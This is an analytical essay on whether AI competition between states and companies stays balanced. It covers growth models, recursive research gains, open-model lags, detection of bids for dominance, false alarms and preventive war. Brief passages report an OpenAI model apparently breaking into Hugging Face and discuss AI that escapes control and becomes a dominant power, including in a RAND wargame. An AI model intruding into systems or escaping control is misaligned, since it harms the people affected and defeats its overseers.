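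$$10 \;\ge\; 13(1-\delta)+8\delta$$

which means that δ must be at least 0.6. If AI raised the first year's gain to 18, δ would have to be at least 0.8. As in RAND's repeated game, a decisive advantage would remove the incentive to cooperate altogether.

The question was still open in 2026. At the second workshop, in December 2025, some participants wanted to plan for life after AGI, while others hoped the difficulty of planning for it would lead people to stop building AGI. The announcement of a third workshop, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, included the question of whether any equilibria "preserve non-competitive human values".

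Patell's result also raises a problem for the case for many poles. With two states, each knows at once when the other has started to squeeze its people and can threaten to respond. With ten, each has to watch nine others, and a small state's first steps may not seem worth answering until several more have followed. Adding powers would make it easier to form a coalition against a leader but could make it harder to protect the people living in any of them.

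## Does a small lead grow or fade?

Two powers that start almost level can end up far apart even if they grow by the same rule. Everything depends on how growth responds to size. Take a leader with a strength of 1.1 and a follower with a strength of 1. If each adds one unit a year, they have 10.1 and 10 after nine years, and a 10 per cent lead has shrunk to 1 per cent. If both grow by the same percentage every year, the lead stays at 10 per cent for ever. If growth is proportional to the square of size, each follows

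$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x^2, \qquad x(t)=\frac{x_0}{1-x_0t}$$

By time 0.9 the leader has reached 110 and the follower only 10.

Measured in time, however, this last lead has not changed. The follower needs about 0.09 units of time to grow from 1 to 1.1, and it reaches every later size, including 110, that much later than the leader did. The lead in time stays constant under any rule in which growth depends only on size. A rival that stays four months behind may therefore be keeping up or falling far behind, depending on how fast the leader is growing. Most measurements of the AI race are in months, so they can be falsely reassuring.

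### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers what would happen if whole economies grew at an accelerating rate. Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, and countries that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on building more of them, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up. The largest economy would then grow fastest, and it might eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

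Trade makes a lead harder to extend, because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could band together and outgrow it. In this model, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. If growth is proportional to size squared, a bloc that starts with 55 per cent will have 96 per cent by the time it has grown a hundredfold, because its rival will have grown only about fivefold. A bloc that starts with 45 per cent falls behind.

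Davidson thinks a leader in AI could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Even a country above that threshold would depend on others, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third. But if output were doubling every few weeks, the country would soon recover, and a leader that could do without trade could demand better terms. Its partners might also hesitate to help it outgrow the rest, because they could be left behind next. Among 100 equally rich people, 51 could outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of those 51 could outgrow the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology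 or a strong government could prevent such a split. That is more convincing for a single country than for an alliance, which has no government over its members.

A temporary economic lead could also become permanent through expansion into space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country with 90 per cent of world output might claim the same share of the solar system's energy. Even if its rivals later matched its technology, they would then have only a tenth of the resources.

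A single company would find all this much harder. In Davidson's example, it acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would pass the rest of the world in nine months. If its capital doubled every year, the company would need more than eight years, and its rivals would have caught up in AI long before then. Davidson at first doubted that capital would double monthly, but later added a note calling the scenario more plausible, because the company's AI would by then be far more advanced than the first AGI.

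### Whether copying keeps pace

A follower can adopt technology the leader has already developed, which is partly how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, and is unsure whether any country would do so.

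American AI companies compete to sell their products abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An AI system rented to a German manufacturer could help it build advanced robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there too. Buyers can also take products apart, and rivals can train their own models on the answers of any model for sale. Even an announcement can reveal a lot to rivals. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing used for each answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

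Critics reply that people leak secrets, spy and take machines apart at human speed. Once AI systems do the research, there are also fewer people to recruit or bribe. A formula makes the disagreement clearer. Let L be the time a follower now needs to copy an advance, s the factor by which AI speeds up the leader's research, and c the factor by which it speeds up copying. The follower is then behind by

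$$\text{years of progress at the old pace}=\frac{L\,s}{c}$$

A follower that needs six months to copy the leader's advances is now half a year behind. If research and copying both become 100 times as fast, the gap is still half a year of progress at today's pace. If research becomes 100 times as fast but copying only ten times, the gap grows to five years of progress at today's pace, and if copying doesn't speed up at all, it grows to 50 years.

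Davidson sees no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with clues. The critics correctly answer that this assumes the follower's AI is about as good as the leader's. Davidson accepts that a six-month lag could be too long during a very rapid burst of progress in software. But the burst would eventually end, and if factories still took years to build, followers would have time to catch up. Some companies could also bargain with both sides. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, might refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the runner-up.

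Whether a small lead grows or fades depends heavily on who can use the best AI. If developers sell it widely, followers can use it to copy the leader. If developers keep their best systems for their own research, invention speeds up, but copying may not. Withholding those systems might lose the leading developer a great deal of revenue, but a government that wanted to dominate could make that decision for it.

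### AI research that speeds up AI research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the process that could make research so fast. It tracks a developer's research capability, x, which rises as the cost of a fixed set of research tasks falls. Because x is logarithmic, a gap of a given size between two developers always means the same percentage difference in what the same research costs them.

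Three quantities decide whether a small improvement leads to larger ones:

- Recursive gain, a, is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way.
- Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next model.
- Frontier hardening, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult.

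Burtsev combines them into a reproduction number, which works much like the one for an infectious disease:

$$R=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a bigger one in the next round of development, while below 1 its effects die away. R is 1.2 when a is 2, σ is 1 and 60 per cent of the gain gets through. It falls to 0.8 if human reviewers can't keep up and only 40 per cent gets through.

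In the basic model, more money, researchers or chips speed up progress but don't change R. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that AI research has begun to amplify itself, and a developer can cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. If an improvement takes τ years to lead to better research, the amplification can never grow faster than (ln R)/τ a year, however much a developer spends.

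Amplification can also end on its own, because hardening increases as researchers use up the discoveries available to a given approach. In Burtsev's illustrations, getting from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback, about 12 years if R rises slightly above 1 for a while, and less than six months with the strongest feedback. Nobody has measured these parameters, so Burtsev chose values to show what could happen.

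Developers also learn from one another by reading papers, hiring staff and using the same tools. Burtsev therefore adds transfer, the gain one developer receives from another's improvement. Several developers can be above the threshold together even if each would be below it alone. In one scenario, three developers who share freely put in 20 per cent less effort than three closed laboratories, but go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years instead of 6.1. The gaps between the closed laboratories' capabilities gradually widen.

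### The condition for a widening gap

Burtsev does not give a condition for one developer to pull away from another. The derivation below is not in the paper, but it follows from its equations for two identical developers without delay. Let k be each developer's own gain and m the transfer it receives from the other, both divided by the hardening rate. A discovery moves the developers off their shared path by small amounts ξ₁ and ξ₂. If v is the speed of progress,

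$$\frac{d\xi_1}{dt}=v\sigma\left[(k-1)\xi_1+m\xi_2\right], \qquad \frac{d\xi_2}{dt}=v\sigma\left[(k-1)\xi_2+m\xi_1\right]$$

Adding the equations gives the joint advance, S = ξ₁ + ξ₂, and subtracting them gives the gap, D = ξ₁ − ξ₂:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=v\sigma(k+m-1)S, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt}=v\sigma(k-m-1)D$$

Joint progress amplifies when own gain plus transfer exceeds 1. The gap widens only when own gain minus transfer exceeds 1.

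The table shows how a joint advance and a gap, both starting at 1, change over time. Time is measured in units of 1/(vσ), the time an advantage would take to fade to 37 per cent of its size without feedback.

| Own gain, k | Transfer, m | Joint advance after 5 units | Gap after 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.14 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| 1.3 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

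With an own gain of 0.9 and a transfer of 0.3, neither developer could sustain acceleration alone. Together they accelerate, because 0.9 plus 0.3 is above 1, and the gap between them closes. With an own gain of 1.3 and a transfer of 0.1, both the joint advance and the gap grow. In this second case, if the leader's research tasks were about 10 per cent cheaper than the follower's at first, they would be about 24 per cent cheaper after five units of time.

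Developers with an own gain of 1.1 and a transfer of 0.3 would each accelerate even alone, but the gap between them would still close. With an own gain of 1.3 and a transfer of 0.1, their joint advance would be just as fast but the gap would grow, so the speed of progress alone does not show whether a lead is growing. Bostrom's second breakthrough would therefore end a balance only if little of the improvement reached the follower.

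A gap widens more slowly when gains take time to come back. If they take half a year, a gap with k − m at 1.2 needs at least 23 months to double, and doubling every three months would require k − m to be at least 4. Faster development cycles would relax this limit, and AI systems that train their successors might shorten those cycles considerably.

In these equations, small and large gaps behave alike, so there is no tipping point. A tipping point appears if transfer weakens as the gap grows, perhaps because the follower's chips can't run the leader's methods or the leader stops publishing. If own gain is 1.2, and transfer starts at 0.3 and falls by 0.0125 for every month of lead, a lead shorter than eight months closes and a longer one widens. If own gain rises slightly, to 1.25, the tipping point falls from eight months to four. Progress in automating research could therefore make a balance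 much more fragile while the measured lead stayed the same.

Relying on diffusion to close the gap also has a drawback. If own gain is 1.3 and transfer is 0.1, raising transfer to 0.4 would close the gap, but it would also raise their sum, which drives joint progress, from 1.4 to 1.7, so everyone would approach dangerous capabilities sooner. Lowering own gain to 1.0 instead would close the gap just as quickly and reduce the sum to 1.1. Governments that want both a balance and more time therefore have more reason to limit the automation of AI research than to spread its results.

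The derivation's main weakness is that it assumes identical developers. In reality, a developer with more chips can progress faster and open a gap even without self-amplifying improvements. The equations also describe only small departures from a shared path.

### How far behind the followers are

So far, followers have mostly stayed within a few months of the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the lag of open models, whose weights anyone can download, by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The lag grows daily and drops with each major release, so any single figure depends heavily on its date. Amazon's Ergo,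 the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release.

Other measurements differ, sometimes even for the same model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using a general index of model performance, put it only 2.2 months behind. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI gives an average of four months since January 2026 across many abilities, whereas Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cyber skills, which may matter most in an attack on a rival's computers.

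Sources also disagree about the trend. On the general index, the lag fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. The comparison of public and private tests found its smallest gap in January 2025, so by that measure the followers have since fallen further behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which are about 4.4 months ahead. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but two fitted curves are weak evidence for that forecast. Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

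Open models are only a rough guide to the balance between countries, because American companies release them too and Chinese companies keep some of their models closed. Direct comparisons of the two countries show a similar narrowing. In May 2023 the best American model scored over 1,300 points on Arena, a ranking of language models, and the best Chinese one fewer than 1,000. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the gap had nearly closed by March 2026. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* gives the remaining American lead as 2.7 per cent. But a ranking of chatbots is weak evidence of which country would be better at automating AI research, and a growing lead would depend on that ability.

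All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer used a new model internally for three months before selling it, a follower that seemed to be three months behind would be six months behind.

### DeepSeek's catch-up in January 2025

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of a follower catching up quickly. When it came out in January 2025, it was 130 days behind OpenAI's preview of o1 on Raschka's measure. A month before R1, DeepSeek's V3 had been almost ten months behind on the general index. The indexes differ, but the company seems to have made up several months with one release. According to Forethought's essay, it copied American training techniques and improved on them.

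R1 is good evidence for diffusion under the conditions of 2025. OpenAI had announced its method and was selling access to the result, so DeepSeek knew that the approach worked and roughly how. A leader that kept its model for its own researchers would give followers far fewer clues. R1 is therefore much weaker evidence about a secret intelligence recursion, whose developer might sell nothing until the recursion was finished.

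The leading companies would like to make such catching up harder. Anthropic argues that democracies can have a commanding lead over China by 2028 if governments tighten controls on advanced chips and disrupt distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures. The measures would slow the follower and reduce transfer, and by the condition derived above, lower transfer makes a lead more likely to grow. That would help a government that wants to win, but it would weaken one of the forces that now keep the balance stable.

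### A widening gap in computing power

The gap in computing power has not narrowed, even though the gap between models has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on this research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still calls the American lead fragile, because electricity supply, building permits and political opposition increasingly limit construction.

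Computing power is less concentrated if companies are the poles. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and that Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. After three years at those rates, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would be about 2.4 times what it was at the start. Such differences in growth can move the lead from one company to another without making any of them dominant.

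Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with about a seventh of the computing power that the United States has added. Either advances spread quickly, or extra compute brings only modest gains in capability, and both would favour the follower. But a lead in compute could matter more once AI systems do most of the research, because a country with seven times as many chips could then run about seven times as many AI researchers of the same quality. A follower could copy the leader's best model and still have a much smaller research workforce.

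### AI's growing part in AI research

AI agents are beginning to do this work. According to Burtsev, they write and debug code, propose experiments, analyse results and reproduce papers, and they can work on technical tasks for increasingly long periods. Research may speed up only a little at first. If AI did a quarter of a company's research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would become only a third faster. If AI did 90 per cent, research would become ten times as fast, so most of the acceleration would come late.

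Researchers already test agents on machine-learning engineering, running experiments and replicating published papers. High scores make a high recursive gain more plausible, but Burtsev points out that these tests don't yet show how much an improvement in AI speeds up the development of its successors. An agent could score well and still produce few improvements that reach the next model. The scores also don't show how much rivals gain from the same progress. When a company sells its best research model, competitors can use it in their own research, which raises transfer along with the company's own gain.

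### How large a lead would be decisive

Even a growing lead may never let its holder dominate anyone. *Against racing to AGI* questions the assumption that some level of AI gives its owner power over everyone one level below. It suggests that a developer at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

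How many months of lead a decisive advantage requires depends on the pace of progress. If the advantage takes 15 levels and the leader gains one level a month, it needs a 15-month lead, far more than most estimates of the current gap. At five levels a month, a three-month lead would be enough, which is roughly Kimi's lag in December 2026. Today's gaps are therefore reassuring only as long as progress doesn't become several times faster.

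The paper also gives reasons to expect followers to stay close. Pushing the frontier may bring diminishing returns, and a follower can catch up by using the leader's models or stealing them. People generally rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means a company could keep out the best-equipped state hackers. However, a stolen model is less useful in a very fast race, because it becomes outdated quickly and the thief needs enough chips to run and improve it. AI might also help developers defend their systems.

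An intelligence explosion could keep a small lead from fading, because the leader might advance through many levels of capability before anyone copied the first. *Against racing to AGI* replies that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and that a state that has lost control doesn't dominate anyone. This is a persuasive reason for a government not to race. The paper lowers the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when neither side races, so a government no longer gains by racing if its rival holds back. But the argument gives little reason to expect the balance to last, since the escaped AI could itself become the dominant power.

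### Measurements that would settle the question

Better data could show early whether a lead is likely to grow. Burtsev lists the main quantities to measure: the effect of better AI on later research, the share of improvements that reach new models, the length of a development cycle, the rate at which progress at the frontier gets harder, and the transfer of advances between developers. Public benchmark scores don't measure any of these directly. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for companies to disclose much more, including how far they have automated their research.

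A developer could estimate its own gain by giving some research teams, chosen at random, last year's model and the others the current one. It would then compare how much each group improved the next model with the same compute. To measure hardening, it could compare the compute and labour needed to improve efficiency by another 10 per cent with what the same improvement took a year earlier. Transfer is harder to measure because it requires records from rivals. An independent body could take, say, twenty important methods and find out when each developer first used each one.

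These estimates would need to be fairly precise. If we knew only that own gain was between 1.0 and 1.4 and transfer between 0.1 and 0.3, the difference could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3, and we couldn't tell whether gaps would close or widen. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep such numbers secret, and governments may have military ones.

Even without this information, analysts could make published lags more useful by using public data to report the leader's pace alongside them. If followers stay four months behind while the leader's pace doubles, the gap in capability doubles, and the lag would have to fall to two months to keep the gap the same. Covering unreleased models too would require developers to tell an inspector or regulator when each one first reached a given score, which would reveal much less than handing over the model.

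## Would a bid for dominance be seen and answered in time?

A growing lead ends the balance only if nobody interrupts it. Rivals who want to stop a bid for dominance have to notice it, decide on a response and carry it out, all within the breakout time, which is how long the bid needs to succeed:

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}<T_{\text{breakout}}$$

Suppose a government needs 30 days to detect a bid for dominance, 50 to decide on a response and 40 to carry it out, or 120 days in all. It would finish about 150 days before a nine-month bid was complete, but 78 days after a six-week bid was.

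In the fast case, better spying alone would not let the government respond in time. Even if it noticed the bid on the first day, deciding and acting would take 90 days, and the bid takes only 42. It would have to raise the alarm at least 48 days before the bid began, based on preparations such as large chip orders. Alternatively, it could delay the project with a cyberattack. If it detected the bid on day 30 and attacked ten days later, setting the project back three months, breakout would move from day 42 to about day 132. The full response would then arrive about 12 days before breakout, but the government would have had only ten days to decide on the attack.

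Detection also depends on luck. The table shows how likely rivals are to notice a bid early enough to stop it, assuming they have a 10 per cent chance each week of noticing it.

| Breakout time | Eight weeks to decide and act | Two weeks to decide and act |
|---|---|---|
| 39 weeks | 96% | 98% |
| 13 weeks | 41% | 69% |
| 6 weeks | 0% | 34% |

Quick decisions make a fast bid for dominance much less likely to succeed, though it still succeeds about two times in three. They make little difference against a slow bid.

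### Seeing the bid begin

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They doubt that a state could keep a superintelligence project secret, because it would need so much hardware. They also expect the project to look very different from civilian AI and to have few ties to the rest of the economy, and inspection has worked in the past under those conditions.

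That describes a government project with its own sites and staff. It fits the AI industry of 2026 less well, because the companies closest to automating AI research also sell AI to the public and can use the same data centres for both. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the work AI agents already do in AI engineering may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. If so, there may be no clear start for a spy to report. If a developer keeps a new model to itself at first, a six-week bid could begin and end before outsiders know the model exists.

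Governments can take as long to decide on a response as to detect a bid for dominance. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents only after the September summit, about four months later. Neither government was in a hurry, so this is weak evidence of how fast they would act in a crisis, but a four-month delay would use up all 120 days in the example.

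### How many alarms would be real

A government can respond sooner if it accepts weaker evidence, but more of its alarms will then be false. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a rival attempts a breakout. An intelligence agency detects 90 per cent of real attempts, and in 5 per cent of the years without one it raises a false alarm. The chance that a given alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.05}\approx0.27$$

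In a thousand such years, there would be 20 attempts, and the agency would catch 18 of them. It would also raise 49 false alarms in the other 980 years. Almost three alarms in four would be false, even though the agency is quite good at its job, because real attempts are so rare. (These rates are invented too, and nobody knows the true ones.)

| False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
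| 5% | 27% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 0.2% | 90% |

The government could instead wait for a second agency, equally good and fully independent, to confirm the alarm. About 87 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real. But only 81 per cent of attempts would trigger alarms from both agencies, and if the second needed another 30 days, the response would take 150 days instead of 120. Real agencies also tend to use the same satellite pictures and informants, so the second opinion would be worth less than this.

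The more powers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will raise a false alarm. If three powers each watch the other two, each power has two rivals it could misjudge, which makes six possible mistakes. If each mistake has a 5 per cent chance of happening in a given year, there is a 26 per cent chance every year that at least one power wrongly concludes that a rival has started a breakout.

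A government may attack in response to an alarm that it believes is probably false. In the earlier model of a frightened state, where destruction was a loss of 100 and war a loss of 10, an attack that was sure to work made sense once the danger passed 10 per cent. If every real bid would succeed and destroy the state, a 27 per cent chance that the alarm is real puts the danger far above that limit. If only half of real bids would succeed, and only half of those would end in the state's destruction, the danger falls to about 7 per cent and the government does better to wait. So what a government expects to happen after a breakout can matter as much as the quality of its spies.

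Letting AI systems launch the response would cut decision time almost to zero, but at the rates above, most automatic attacks would hit a rival that had done nothing. Rendall and colleagues think automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. The states most worried about responding too late may therefore be the most willing to remove the people who could recognise a mistake.

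People misread each other too. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Both teams saw the same moves, so more surveillance would not have helped them much.

An AI incident in 2026 shows how a false alarm could arise without any government acting. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* recounts that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, discovered a break-in but didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI disclosed that one of OpenAI's own models had done it. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told The Washington Post that people would have treated the same act by a Chinese model as cyberwarfare. The article also describes a hypothetical case in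 which a private group's use of a hacking AI leads two governments towards a world war.

OpenAI's admission settled the matter at Hugging Face, but a hostile government could hardly rely on an admission from its rival. It could use a hotline to ask whether a breakout was under way, but the rival would deny it whether guilty or innocent, so the denial would be weak evidence unless the rival let inspectors check it.

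### Why a declining power might not wait

So far the danger has come from not knowing what a rival is doing, but war can also start when both sides know everything. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war destroys things both sides value and some bargain should leave both better off. One answer is that each side has reason to hide or exaggerate its strength. Another is the commitment problem, where a rising power may later break its promise. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how a large and rapid shift in power can cause war in this way even without uncertainty.

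In a simple example, two states divide a prize worth 1 a year forever. Each values a year's prize at 0.9 of the previous year's, so the whole prize is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If they fight a war, the winner takes the whole prize permanently and each side loses 1 from the fighting. The declining state has an even chance of winning today, so war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to it. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to q.

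From then on, the rising side need only offer what war would then be worth to the other, which is 10q − 1. The most it can do before that is to hand over the entire prize for the first year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

$$1+0.9\,(10q-1)=0.1+9q$$

This reaches 4 only if q is at least 0.433, so if the declining side expects its odds to drop below about 43 per cent within the year, no offer can prevent war.

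A binding promise could prevent war. Say the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall from 50 to 30 per cent, and the rising side promises it 45 per cent of the prize for ever. The declining side would get 4.5 and the rising side 5.5, both more than the 4 that each can expect from war. But if the promise isn't binding, the rising side would demand a new bargain a year later, when it would have a 70 per cent chance of winning and war would be worth 6 to it. The declining side can see this coming, so it attacks while its chances are still even.

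The speed of the decline matters more than its total size. In this example, a fall from 50 to 30 per cent in one year leads to war. If the odds instead fell by 5 points a year for four years, the rising side could give up enough each year to keep the peace. In six weeks it could hand over only about 0.12, enough to offset a fall of about 0.7 percentage points. If AI squeezed four years of change into a few months, a decline that would have passed peacefully could lead to war.

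This result is a problem for a balance among AI powers because it holds even with perfect inspection. If inspectors truthfully reported that a rival would be far ahead next year, the declining side would learn that it had one year left to act. Inspection helps if it can also stop or slow the shift in power.

A higher cost of war has the opposite effect. If war costs 4 instead of 1, fighting now is worth only 1 to the declining side, and the rising side can match that by giving up the prize for one year. Peace then holds no matter how far the declining side's odds of winning fall later. A nuclear war would cost both sides much more than four-tenths of almost any prize, and this is the best reason I know to doubt that a nuclear power would start one over AI.

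The example assumes, though, that a loser is, at worst, left with nothing. If the declining side expects the winner to destroy it, a loss of 10, then waiting could be worth as little as 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, and even the more damaging war looks better. Signals of restraint are meant to remove this fear.

### The case for and against expecting preventive war

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to destroy the programme. Missile strikes on data centres would mean going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

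On the other hand, Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The United States also risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's best AI was plainly going through an intelligence explosion.

The first doubt is the weakest, because it relies on officials staying ignorant. By September 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on superintelligence, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought it was science fiction. The point about harmless-looking activity is stronger. During the Cuban missile crisis, American aircraft had photographed the missiles, and President Kennedy could order a naval blockade before deciding whether to bomb anything. A government worried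 about a rival's training run would probably have no comparable evidence, and it would have fewer obvious steps between protest and attack.

Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the variables that make states more or less likely to launch a preventive attack. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, argues that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is greater still if they expect rapid change and a lasting reward for whoever gets there first. A government can hold these beliefs even if they are false.

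The newsletter Import AI concludes that a government that fully believes what it hears about powerful AI may be more inclined to attack. This is a risk of informing governments as early as possible, which most people would recommend. Keeping officials uninformed is still a poor way to preserve a balance, because a single impressive demonstration could change their minds overnight and leave no time for diplomacy.

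Katzke and Futerman make the strongest case that war is likely, but it depends on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They take these assumptions from people who want the United States to race, and don't defend them. They argue that anyone who accepts both must also accept that rivals would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it.

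On these assumptions, a state can race without a serious risk of war in only three cases. One is that its rivals don't understand what superintelligence means, which contradicts the second assumption. Another is that it keeps the project secret, which Katzke and Futerman think is probably impossible. The last is that its rivals believe they could still win the race.

The last case describes late 2026 fairly well, since the best Chinese models are months, not years, behind the American ones. A country that close behind has a reason to keep competing. This makes the plan for a commanding American lead riskier than its supporters acknowledge, because if the plan succeeded, China would still fear losing but no longer hope to win.

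Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. They expect the fighting to stay short of all-out war because both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange. The rival would only need to do enough damage to cancel the leader's head start. If the leader was four months ahead, damage that took four months to repair would be enough. That is much easier than ending a country's AI programme, which partly answers Mazarr's objection that neither side could hit hundreds of targets without nuclear weapons.

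The attacker would be betting that the victim would accept the damage rather than escalate. The victim, believing it was a few months from permanent safety, would have as much reason to fight as the attacker had. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that full nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as letting the United States finish. They think a non-nuclear attack is more likely because it seems safer to the side that launches it.

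Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if military power jumped suddenly. If it grew gradually, rivals could keep up through their own projects or interfere in time. A gradual bid for dominance is therefore easy to answer and may not need an answer, but the response that a sudden bid requires may come too late. The danger to peace probably lies between these cases, when a government can see the bid coming and has just enough time to attack.

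An attack makes sense only if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear arsenal. Fearon doubts that it could, in a chapter of RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). As Rendall and colleagues summarise the argument, countermeasures could make it harder to find submarines or shoot down missiles, and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If that is right, a state could let its rival win the race and still be safe, but it would have to be very confident of this. Rendall and colleagues compare people guessing what a superintelligence could do to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. They add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

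A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's hackers had already compromised its forces. Its leaders would have to decide quickly, using huge streams of AI-generated data, some of which a third country might have faked.

The location of the chip industry could also lead to war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. An AI race would raise the value of controlling Taiwan, so a crisis that began over sovereignty could become a conflict over who gets to build the next generation of AI.

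Katzke and Futerman still think that states can avoid all this. Each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected the other to, so being able to verify restraint could be enough. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. RAND's sabotage game is more pessimistic, because the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the contest even less stable. The models differ mainly in how much a state gains by moving first, which nobody can measure.

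### How players behave in games

No government has yet faced a rival's bid for superintelligence, so researchers ask people to act one out. The largest series is RAND's Day After AGI exercises. Girven reports 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Each run took two hours, and the total was more than 1,400 player hours, so an average run had about 13 players.

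In these exercises, someone playing the National Security Advisor leads a discussion of what the United States should do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had to act. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more aggressive. This is roughly what the commitment problem predicts, and the players reached it in two hours of conversation without working through any equations.

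*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another scenario, in which players formed a simulated committee of the National Security Council. The players chose incompatible responses depending on whom they held responsible. If a country's own AI systems have escaped control, it may want to switch them off and ask its rivals for help. If a rival is behind the trouble, the same steps could leave the country defenceless. A government therefore has reason to identify the culprit before it acts, but doing so takes days that the timing condition may not allow.

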